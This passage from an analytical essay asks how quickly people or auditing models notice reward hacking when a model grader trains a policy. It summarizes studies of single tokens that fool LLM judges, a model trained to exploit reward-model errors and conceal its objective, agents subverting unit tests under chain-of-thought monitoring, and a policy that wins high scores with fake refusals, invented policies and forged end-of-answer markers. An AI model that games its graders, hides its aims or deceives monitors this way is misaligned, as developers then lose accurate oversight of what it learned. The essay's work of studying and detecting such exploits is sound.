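Bai and colleagues report that an assistant they had earlier trained on human feedback often refused to answer controversial questions. Once a user had made an objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The team traced this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

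The crowdworkers had read those replies and followed their instructions, which were to choose the more harmless of two responses. "I can't answer that" is completely harmless. Workers who thought the assistant was becoming useless could not record that in their choice, and thumbs ratings have the same limitation. For the comparison tests in their 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues changed the instructions so that workers preferred the less evasive response when two were equally harmless.

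A comment box would help, as long as someone reads the comments. Raters who can report that the last 30 answers all ended the same way have a much higher d than raters who read the same text but can only click A or B. Without comments, the developer receives only the labels from thousands of paid readings.

The timing of the raters' reading also matters more than the number of raters. Raters who finish before reinforcement learning begins never see the outputs in which a new exploit appears, so n is the same whether the reward model learned from them or from another model. On this first mechanism, human raters have an advantage over graders only if they keep reading new outputs.

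### What the records can make up for

Exploitation of a model grader can be easier to trace in one respect, because the training software can store every output with its score. An LLM judge may also write down its reasons. OpenAI depended on such records to diagnose the goblin problem, since it had to compare outputs from past training. Human ratings leave records too, but they usually cover far fewer outputs. A developer can also have a grader score an answer with and without the goblin as many times as needed, whereas the same human rater can't easily judge the second version afresh.

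Good records shorten the time between first noticing a problem and recognizing what it is. They help less before anyone has noticed anything, because someone has to think of something to search for. OpenAI searched for "goblin" after a researcher had run into a few goblins, and it found the raccoons and pigeons only in the investigation that followed.

Models that read transcripts don't need a search term, and they can do well when a policy's reasoning makes its misbehaviour plain. In a post on chain-of-thought monitoring, OpenAI described a model that monitored an agent as it learned to complete partly written code so that it passed a set of tests. The monitor could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions and final outputs, and it flagged attempts to subvert the tests very successfully. Even so, the agent found two exploits, each of which affected nearly all of the training environments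 before the team noticed it. The agent was exploiting tests written in code rather than a model grader, but the difficulty of reading enough outputs is the same.

A model reader greatly increases n, but d may stay low, especially if the reader has the same blind spots as the grader. A large n makes up for a low d only if the flags are worth following up. Suppose a model reads 1.5 million transcripts, 1% of which contain an exploit, and flags one in a thousand of the transcripts with exploits. That gives 15 correct flags. If the model also wrongly flags 1% of the other transcripts, it adds almost 15,000 false alarms. A person who checks 50 flags a day would then find an exploit about once every 20 days, compared with once every two days if they checked 50 random transcripts a day instead.

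Summaries spare people most of this checking, but they can leave out odd wording, because a summary records what an answer was about and whether anything in it seemed strange. If an answer on bicycle repair calls a loose bolt a little goblin, a sensible summary will mention the bolt and omit the goblin. Counting uses of the word "goblin" would find the pattern faster than a careful person or model could, but a developer has to suspect the word before counting it.

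## Whether a person would recognise the exploit

Reading outputs helps only if the reader can tell that something is wrong. A model grader might make this harder, because it can reward patterns that mean nothing to people. This worry covers three cases, and the probability d that a reader recognises the exploit in one reading is very different for each. *Meaningless strings*, such as a lone colon in place of the answer to a maths problem, look absurd to any reader. *Aggregate habits*, such as the goblins in ChatGPT's metaphors, are harmless in one output and reveal a problem only across thousands. *Invisible patterns* are statistical regularities that no reader could see, however many outputs they read.

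### Meaningless strings

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe finding these strings when a training run collapsed. They were training a policy on questions with reference answers. An LLM judge, the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with the reference and output YES or NO. The policy received a reward of 1 for YES and 0 for NO.

During the run, responses shrank sharply to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy abruptly diverged from its starting model. When the researchers looked at the outputs, they found no solutions. The policy was writing "Solution", "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." and then stopping, and the judge kept marking this as correct. The policy probably found these phrases easily because ordinary answers often begin with them, so it only had to stop early.

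The team then tested ten strings on a range of judges: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, the three English phrases, and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each string as the whole answer to questions from five test sets. None of the strings answers anything, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table gives some of the rates. GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic problems, and AIME contains hard competition problems.

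| Judge | Colon, GSM8K | Colon, AIME | "Thought process:", GSM8K | "Thought process:", AIME | Average over all strings and test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 89.2% | 94.0% | 86.5% | 91.1% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.8% | 49.3% | 90.9% | 82.3% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 1.0% | 21.1% | 1.5% | 14.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.0% | 50.2% | 2.6% | 34.4% | 12.4% |
| General-Verifier | 0.7% | 5.7% | 37.9% | 87.0% | 9.7% |
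| o1 | 16.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% | 1.4% | 6.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

How often a judge accepts these strings on one test set is a poor guide to how often it accepts them on another. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted "Thought process:" far more often on the competition problems than on the easy ones, and OpenAI's o1 did the opposite. General-Verifier, a model built to check answers, almost never accepted a colon on GSM8K but accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of the AIME problems. Larger judges weren't reliably safer either. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters accepted the strings less often than those with 32 or 72 billion.

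Comparing a judge's marks with people's, a common check, would have missed all this. On 500 ordinary responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human markers almost as well as GPT-4o did. Its kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.88, against 0.90 for GPT-4o. The judge was good at telling right attempts from wrong ones but failed on responses that weren't attempts at all, which people wouldn't normally include in a test.

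To build a more robust judge, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded examples and had GPT-4o mini write a solution to each. They kept only the first sentence, which usually described what the solution would do, and labelled it wrong. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the old and new examples together. These judges, called Master-RM, accepted almost none of the ten strings, though the added examples didn't include them. The smaller judge also agreed with human marking as well as GPT-4o did, so it hadn't simply learned to reject answers more often.

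The repair was incomplete, as Li, Wu and Liu (2025) found in *AdvJudge-Zero* other short strings, at least one of which fooled Master-RM on about 2% to 10% of prompts, depending on the test set. In their training runs on maths problems, the policy exploited an ordinary Qwen3-30B judge in five runs out of ten. It did not exploit a version of the judge they had trained to reject such strings in any run.

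Newer judges vary just as much. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried 14 strings on 471 maths problems with two models released in 2026. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems, "True" on 0.4%, and no other string on any. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% but an opening brace, "{", on 84.7%. A developer who had tested the second judge only with "Thought process:", the phrase the earlier paper made famous, would have thought it fairly safe. Both models are open, and we can't tell from these results how the leading commercial models would do.

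A flaw in a judge also does no harm until the policy produces a string that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues trained a small policy, without special preparation, against a judge that accepts "{" on 63% of problems. Only five of the policy's 76,800 outputs were of the 14 types, and it never adopted the exploit. The researchers had to plant the strings in the policy's fine-tuning data to study which ones it would exploit.

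When a planted string did take over, it was easy to notice. Those runs took 2.7 hours on average, compared with 5.5 to 7 hours for the others, because the outputs became so short. People could also recognise the strings by reading the responses. Two annotators labelled 150 responses, a mixture of exploits, failed exploits and ordinary wrong answers, without seeing how the researchers' software had classified them. Their labels matched the software's on all 150, and they agreed with each other on all 30 responses that both labelled. They worked from written definitions of each type, which someone auditing an ordinary run wouldn't have, but a person could see without a definition that "{" is not the answer to an algebra problem.

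A policy could make a string less conspicuous by adding it to a full page of wrong working, where a stray colon looks like a typing error. A reader would then have to find the mathematical mistake, which takes much longer than noticing that there is no mathematics. Li and colleagues found that their strings worked on judges less often in this form, though they still worked on some.

### Aggregate habits

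A single recipe with chocolate in it is not unusual, but if a policy adds chocolate to many more recipes than it used to, including ones where it doesn't belong, something in training probably rewards it. Rewarding chocolate in recipes is one of 52 imaginary reward model errors used in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. Their experiment, which Anthropic ran in 2025, tested whether people could work out what was wrong with a model that exploited such errors.

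Other errors on the list were a preference for an unidiomatic naming style for Python variables and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The researchers generated documents, including paper abstracts, company memos and a food blog, all written as if a University of Oxford study had discovered the errors. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents to teach it about the errors. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that had those 47 errors.

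The model also began to exploit the five errors that the researchers had held out, although training had never rewarded it for doing so. It picked up new ones too. For example, after reading a fake news story about reward models giving higher scores to answers with code blocks, it put a needless code block in an answer about solar panels. Without the documents, the same training produced much less of this behaviour, so the model was drawing on what it had learned about reward models. For an auditor, this means that dozens of seemingly unrelated habits can have a single cause, and that removing the known ones may leave others in place.

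Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. To succeed, a team had to attribute the model's odd behaviour to errors in reward models and list more than 90% of the 52 errors. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about these errors, after which compiling the list was easy.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours | Total researcher-hours |
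|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's parameters and training data | Inspecting its internal activity | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's parameters and training data | Cataloguing odd behaviour, then inspecting internal activity | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Same, but without the tool for inspecting internal activity | Starting the model's replies for it, then searching the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Not discovered | 14+ | 70+ |

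Teams 1 and 2 used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. Team 1's only researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI behaving in concerning ways and looked at which features became active. One of them led the researcher to the documents about reward models. Team 2 started by chatting with the model and noting its quirks, and reached the same kind of feature much later.

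Team 3 began the model's replies with a phrase such as "I should remember not to mention" and let the model continue. In hundreds of samples, the team noticed repeated references to reward models and an Oxford study. It also found an invented person's name in one training example and searched the rest of the data for it. That search happened to find one of the documents when the team was about to search for "reward model" anyway.

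Team 4 found less than 15% of the model's habits and never found their cause, even though the organisers had pointed out one habit, the model's tendency to end poems with a stanza about the poem itself. The team couldn't rule out that somebody had trained the model to do each odd thing separately. Looking at the training data, which was mostly ordinary chat, would have excluded many of these explanations.

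People had little trouble noticing early on that the model was odd, but they struggled to understand why. The model often added an element's atomic number or a country's population in brackets, because it had learned that reward models score this highly. Some of the teams spent time searching these numbers for coded messages. They could not recognise the exploit until somebody could connect the model's habits with a reward.

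The game was harder than an ordinary audit because Marks and colleagues had trained the model to hide its objective when questioned, which a normal training run wouldn't do. The teams also couldn't test a suspicious habit on the simulated reward model, as real developers can with their grader. But the game was easier because about 450 of the 4.5 million texts given to the successful teams listed the errors outright, and real training data contains no such guide to a particular grader's errors. There were only four teams, of different sizes and backgrounds, so their hours are better read as examples than as a measurement of how long such audits take.

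Conversation became even less useful in a public replication. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, with 46 trained errors and 5 held out. This model also exploited the held-out errors. At first, when an automated questioner asked why it had restated a percentage as odds and then recommended some documentaries, it attributed this to the reward models used in its training. After it was trained against such confessions, it replied that odds were simply a helpful way to express probabilities.

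Marks's team still drew out information about the errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples with two indirect methods, such as having the model write the user's side of the conversation. In the replication, both rates fell to almost zero. One internal feature became active where the model exploited an error, whether by adding a population figure or recommending a film, but it also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run an auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped anyone who wasn't already looking for the exploits.

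When the developer has no documents to find and no confession to rely on, the remaining way to catch a habit is to count it. Suppose a habit normally appears in a share b of outputs, and an exploit raises that share by Δ. For the rise to stand three standard deviations above chance variation, someone has to count it in about

$$m = \frac{9\,b\,(1-b)}{\Delta^2}$$

outputs. If chocolate normally appears in 5% of recipes and the exploit raises this to 15%, then m is about 43. If the exploit raises it only to 6%, m is about 4,300. A person could read 43 recipes in a day, but at 50 a day the larger sample would take almost three months, and that assumes the person is reading nothing but recipes and already suspects chocolate. Software can count everything without a suspicion. However, a jump of three standard deviations happens by chance about once in 700 tries, so counting 10,000 different words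 would flag about 13 innocent ones.

Some habits are far stronger than this. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained a range of policies against reward models. They mainly studied whether a lie detector could make the training labels more honest, but they also checked whether the policies had learned to exploit the reward. They asked GPT-4o to check batches of responses for artefacts, such as odd punctuation, repeated tokens and nonsense, and for templates, such as recurring openings or closings.

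Artefacts were rare in the Llama policies, but many responses began with "Certainly" or ended by asking whether the user would like more information. The smallest Qwen policy opened nearly all its responses with "Unfortunately", often followed by "I must inform you". Many of these responses were truthful, so the policy seemed to have learned a phrase that scored well whatever came after it. Someone who read only one response would think the assistant was being polite about bad news, but they would see the template at once if they read ten in a row.

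This is some evidence that training against a reward model produces readable habits more often than gibberish, but it is limited because a model checked the responses for artefacts. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with a person on 86% of 50 responses, but those judgements were about whether the responses were deceptive, not whether they contained artefacts. They had also limited how far the policies could drift from their starting models, partly to avoid reward hacking, and a policy with more freedom might have produced stranger text.

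### Invisible patterns

Patterns that no reader could see can affect training. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model passes on a preference through data unrelated to that preference. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) investigated how this works in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In their version, they instruct a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student" model on about 10,000 of the remaining lists and ask it about its favourite animal.

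In one set of tests, the share of the student's replies that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. A person could have studied the number lists at length without noticing any connection to wolves, since nothing in them refers to an animal.

The effect is fragile, however. Fine-tuning in these tests included a standard opening instruction telling the students that they were Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. When Nief and colleagues left this instruction out at the test, the share fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. The effect also depended on LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on to it. It weakened when the add-on was too small or too large, and disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the model's parameters. These limits may not apply to OpenAI's models, because Cloud's team found the effect reliably there too and OpenAI hasn't published how its fine-tuning service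 works.

Nief and colleagues show, in experiments without a grader, that an invisible pattern can carry a preference from one model to another. They don't show such a pattern arising as an exploit of a grader, and neither do Zhao and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues or Hollinsworth and colleagues. But these last three teams looked for features of the text that somebody could describe, so they could easily have missed a slight preference for certain digits.

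Reinforcement learning may also be a poor way to create such a pattern. A student in the number experiment learns from every digit the teacher wrote, whereas a policy trained with GRPO gets one score for a whole answer. If a grader slightly preferred certain digits, that preference would affect each score far less than everything else in the answer. A consistent bias can still add up over thousands of groups, so an invisible exploit remains possible. If one arose, d would be exactly zero, and a developer could only notice that the proxy score was rising faster than the reference quality.

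### Compared with persuasion

Once a meaningless string has taken over a training run, almost every output contains it and almost any reader would recognise it. Both p and d are then close to 1, so the delay is roughly the time until somebody next opens a file of outputs. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study, however, tested programs and still accepted many that were wrong. Those who rejected a program had found a bug, but that alone would not show them that training was rewarding convincing bugs. So the most machine-like exploits are the easiest for people to recognise. Human raters who were still reading fresh outputs would stop them almost immediately by marking down any answer that was just a colon.

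Illegibility does lengthen the delay when the exploit is an aggregate habit, because even a careful expert who reads one output at a time has a very low d. But these habits can also start with the preferences of human raters. Exploitation of model graders would go unnoticed longer here only if model graders rewarded more of these habits, or ones that people find harder to notice. Lambert's rule of thumb about bias in model judgements suggests that they do, but none of these experiments trained the same policy against both human raters and a model grader and compared the resulting habits.

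## Why a second model can miss what the grader missed

No person can read every output of a large training run, but a second model can audit the grader by judging each accepted answer again. The second model misses an exploit when it makes the same mistake as the grader, and training makes these shared mistakes matter much more than they would in an ordinary double check.

### How training changes the odds

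Suppose two judges each accept 20% of bad outputs as good. If their errors are independent, both accept a given bad output only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The figure rises if their errors tend to fall on the same outputs. For two judges with the same miss rate m, and a correlation ρ between their errors that is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

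At a correlation of 0.6, both judges miss the same 13.6% of bad outputs (0.04 + 0.096). That is more than three times the 4% they would both miss if their errors were independent, but the pair would still catch over 86%.

This calculation treats bad outputs as a random mixture, but training weeds out the ones that the grader rejects, so the bad answers that remain are mostly ones it misses. The relevant figure is then how often the second judge misses an output that the first has already missed:

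$$P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first missed}) = m + \rho\,(1-m)$$

If the grader and the auditor each miss 20% of exploited outputs and their errors are independent, the auditor would also miss 20% of the outputs the grader missed. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, it would miss 68% of them. Out of 1,000 exploited outputs that the grader missed, the independent auditor would object to 800 and the correlated one to only 320.

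Even 320 objections might be enough to alert a developer, as long as the auditor rarely objects to good answers. But an exploit is a repeated pattern, and the 68% miss rate could arise in two ways. The auditor might miss each exploit about two times in three, in which case it would soon flag some examples of every exploit. Or it might always miss 68 exploits out of 100 and always catch the other 32. Consistent misses of this second kind are a problem for any automated check, including the detection agent that Wang and colleagues built to read training outputs.

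### How alike models' mistakes are

Models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another set of questions, most of which had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% by chance.

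More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On the four-option questions, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement by only about two percentage points. On the other set, a shared company added about seven points, as did a shared architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

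To show how this distorts grading, they also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This judge gave weaker models too much credit because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Their measure, called CAPA, therefore compares the observed agreement with what two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

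$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both would pick the same wrong option on just over 1%, for an expected agreement of about 65%. If they instead agree on 80%, their CAPA is about 0.42. A value of 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects near-ties.

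Goel and colleagues then had nine judges grade free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and this held after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher, 51% to 41%, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

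Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models had higher CAPA values, meaning their mistakes were more alike. Harder questions explained little of this. The models date from early 2025 or before, and multiple-choice questions are only a stand-in for grading, but the trend suggests that better models may not make more independent auditors.

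Measured correlations between judges are lower than the 0.6 in the example. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a mean of 0.24 across different models. With a miss rate of 20%, the second judge would miss about 51% of what the first had missed at a correlation of 0.39, and about 39% at 0.24. Such an auditor would be useful, but much less so than an independent one.

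### Different designs, same errors

The correlation could fall further if the auditor worked differently from the grader. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with decision models, which are cheap classifiers that assign a probability to each permitted answer and write no reasoning. They compared two of these, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All the judges applied the same rubrics to material that people had already rated, such as learners' essays and chatbot dialogues.

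On each of seven datasets, the researchers took the 12 errors about which a decision model was most confident and compared them with the LLM judges' verdicts on the same items. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts and the Decider's in 86.5%. To find out how much of this was coincidence, the researchers checked how often each judge gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. That rate was 50.3% for Jev's errors and 47.9% for the Decider's. More expensive judges still repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

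These figures need careful interpretation because they cover only the most confident errors. On the datasets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters had disagreed about. Jev and all three LLM judges also gave lower ratings on average than people did on six of the seven datasets, so many of the shared errors were probably too harsh. An exploit needs judges that are too lenient on the same outputs.

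Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions that the rubric left out. If so, the judges shared errors partly because they all had the same incomplete instructions, and replacing one judge with another would not supply the missing conventions.

### An exploit that the stronger judge also rewarded

The studies so far compare judges on ordinary material. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against one judge and tracked how a stronger judge evaluated the results.

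Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the stronger judge and treated its scores, from 0 to 9, as the gold standard. They used about 164,000 of its verdicts to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the non-reasoning judges to give only a score, and the reasoning judges first to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then to match its scores through reinforcement learning.

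The team trained three small policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, which took around 120 hours. At intervals, gpt-oss-120b scored each policy's answers to 1,000 prompts not used in training. Those scores did not influence the policy, so gpt-oss-120b acted as an auditor.

The audit worked with non-reasoning judges. Most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from the judge they trained against, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell, so a developer who compared the two would have known something was wrong. A larger training judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

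With reasoning judges, both scores rose. Progress under gpt-oss-120b was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster, as if the policy had suddenly learned to write well.

The researchers discovered what had happened by reading the outputs. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. The policy model, trained from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, instead output a refusal stating that a platform policy prohibited the essay. After the refusal came a fake end-of-answer marker, a comment praising the refusal as correct, and the text of an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had requested. The team inspected about 100 outputs and consistently found the same strategy.

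gpt-oss-120b still gave the outputs high scores after the team rewrote its instructions several times and added rules aimed at this trick. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of the much larger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts.

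A policy trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the two parts. It had learned to add requirements to the user's request that its own answer already met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and mark down the other answer for ignoring them.

A training judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether gpt-oss-120b would expose the exploit. The table gives this agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect.

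| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Did its score expose the exploit? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Yes |
| 8B, imitated its reasoning | 89.3 | No |
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning, but trained only on its scores | 86.0 | Yes |
| 4B, imitated its reasoning | 85.9 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, but trained only on its scores | 85.1 | Yes |

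Two of the 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than one point, yet gpt-oss-120b exposed the policies trained against one and rewarded those trained against the other. Unlike the other judges, those in the "No" rows had imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. A policy that learned to exploit such a judge was probably trained against a small copy of the auditor. The correlations measured on ordinary outputs may therefore be far too low for an exploit if the grader learned from the auditor, or too high if the exploit depends on a quirk of the grader alone.

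The policies trained from Qwen models didn't do as well on Arena-Hard. OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so the experiment doesn't show that another company's judge would have accepted the refusals. Both models also date from 2025, and newer judges may not accept them. Still, anyone who read a few of the answers would have noticed that they contained no essay, but neither judge's scores gave a developer a reason to read them.

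### Judges from other developers

An obvious remedy is to audit with another company's models. This would have helped in the experiments with meaningless strings, because GPT-4o accepted them far less often than Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that the policy had exploited.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to audit a grader during training. The grader checked a policy's answers to medical and science questions against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted the criteria for which the policy had newly begun to earn credit but which all three auditors rejected.

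When GPT-4o-mini was the grader, the share of new credits that the auditors rejected rose from 39% to 65% for medical questions and from 63% to 75% for science questions. When gpt-oss-120b was the grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The auditors thus exposed the exploitation of the weak grader. But they were also much stronger than GPT-4o-mini, and one came from the same company, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the benefit came from using other developers' models.

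Both graders gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was just on the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as the other grader, but the mix was nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the weaknesses belong to rubric grading in general. The auditors used the same rubrics, so they may share some of these weaknesses. If even one auditor made the same mistake as the grader, the count left that credit out, so the true rate of exploitation could be higher.

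### Larger panels

Adding more judges brings less than one would hope. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

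*Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, which together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes. It also shows that changing the model reduces shared errors somewhat. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, well above the mean of 0.24 for different models.

A majority vote is a poor way to use a panel as an audit, though, because one judge's objection is enough to catch an exploit. An average judge in Kohli's panel was wrong on about 325 items, and all the other judges were also wrong on 51 of these. At least one other judge was therefore right on about 84% of the items that an average judge got wrong.

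The drawback is the number of false alarms. The nine judges were unanimous on only 319 items, so following up every disagreement would have meant checking the other 681. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and an ordinary set of outputs would cause less disagreement. Even so, a developer would probably do better to watch for a rising rate of disagreement than to investigate each case.

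### Judges that see different evidence

Two judges can also miss the same errors because neither has the information needed to catch them. Wen and colleagues' reward models, for example, never received the stories that the policy was answering questions about. Another reward model without the stories would have been just as unable to check the policy's claims, no matter who had trained it.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied only what a judge could see. In one example, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't say. The answer sounded careful, and a judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them quoted a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

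The researchers then tested three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Showing a judge the document raised its score by about 0.2, while changing the judge made a difference of only about 0.02, even though Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini.

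Giving the judge more material can make it less accurate. When it checked news summaries against the original article, its balanced accuracy was 0.769. Adding a correct human-written summary lowered this to 0.618, because the judge began to reject true sentences that the human summary left out. A reference answer did improve its judgements on questions with a single right answer. When the judge saw only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found almost as many errors as it did with the whole source but raised slightly more false alarms.

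The authors work for a company, Hosho, and report that only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the thresholds they had set in advance. They also studied ordinary errors rather than exploits a policy had learned. But their main comparison is simple and bears directly on the choice of an auditor. If the grader never sees the source, an auditor that does see it can catch a false citation, even when both are the same model.

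In Liu's experiment, by contrast, gpt-oss-120b had all the information it needed, since it saw both the request for an essay and the refusal. A narrower question, such as whether the answer names any habits, might have helped. That could be why the same model performed better as a grader for Mahmoud and colleagues, who had it check specific criteria, although the policies and prompts also differed.

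Specific criteria also leave gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even with the stronger grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubric mostly rewarded answers for including things, so more judges using the same rubric would have approved of the change. An audit that asked which answer was better overall revealed the problem.

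### Human auditors of human raters

People can share blind spots too, as the robot's false grasp showed, and training on human ratings also favours bad outputs that raters accept. Detection therefore depends on how often a human auditor accepts the same outputs.

Some evidence suggests that people's errors are less alike than models' errors. Kohli estimates that the human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on three datasets where the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. Six datasets in Rao and Callison-Burch's study had several raters for each item. On five of them, Jev and the LLM judges agreed with one another more than individual raters agreed with the average of the other raters.

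Both comparisons are biased in people's favor, however, because people supplied the reference answers. Kohli counts the majority view of 100 annotators as correct, so a mistake that most of them make doesn't count as a mistake. The figures indicate that people's individual errors are more varied, but can't measure how many errors nearly everyone shares. Training on human ratings would exploit those shared errors.

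A study of forecasting avoids this problem, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the chances of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research gives for human forecasters.

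That contrast carries over poorly to grading, and the 0.77 itself is less striking than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome recorded as 0 or 1. Every forecaster's error on a question therefore contains the same outcome, which pushes the errors together. Suppose two people ignore the questions and pick numbers between 0 and 1 at random, and half the events happen. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each random forecast a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

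$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/12} = 0.75$$

Two people who know nothing and never confer would therefore appear almost as correlated as the three models. A fair comparison would need human and model forecasts on the same questions, measured the same way.

Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters tended to overestimate the same kinds of events as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. Five points are too few to prove much, but the result fits the idea that models pick up human biases from what people write. If so, a person auditing a model grader may share some of its blind spots, especially where the exploit is a matter of taste or plausibility.

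## Why a rising score is taken for progress

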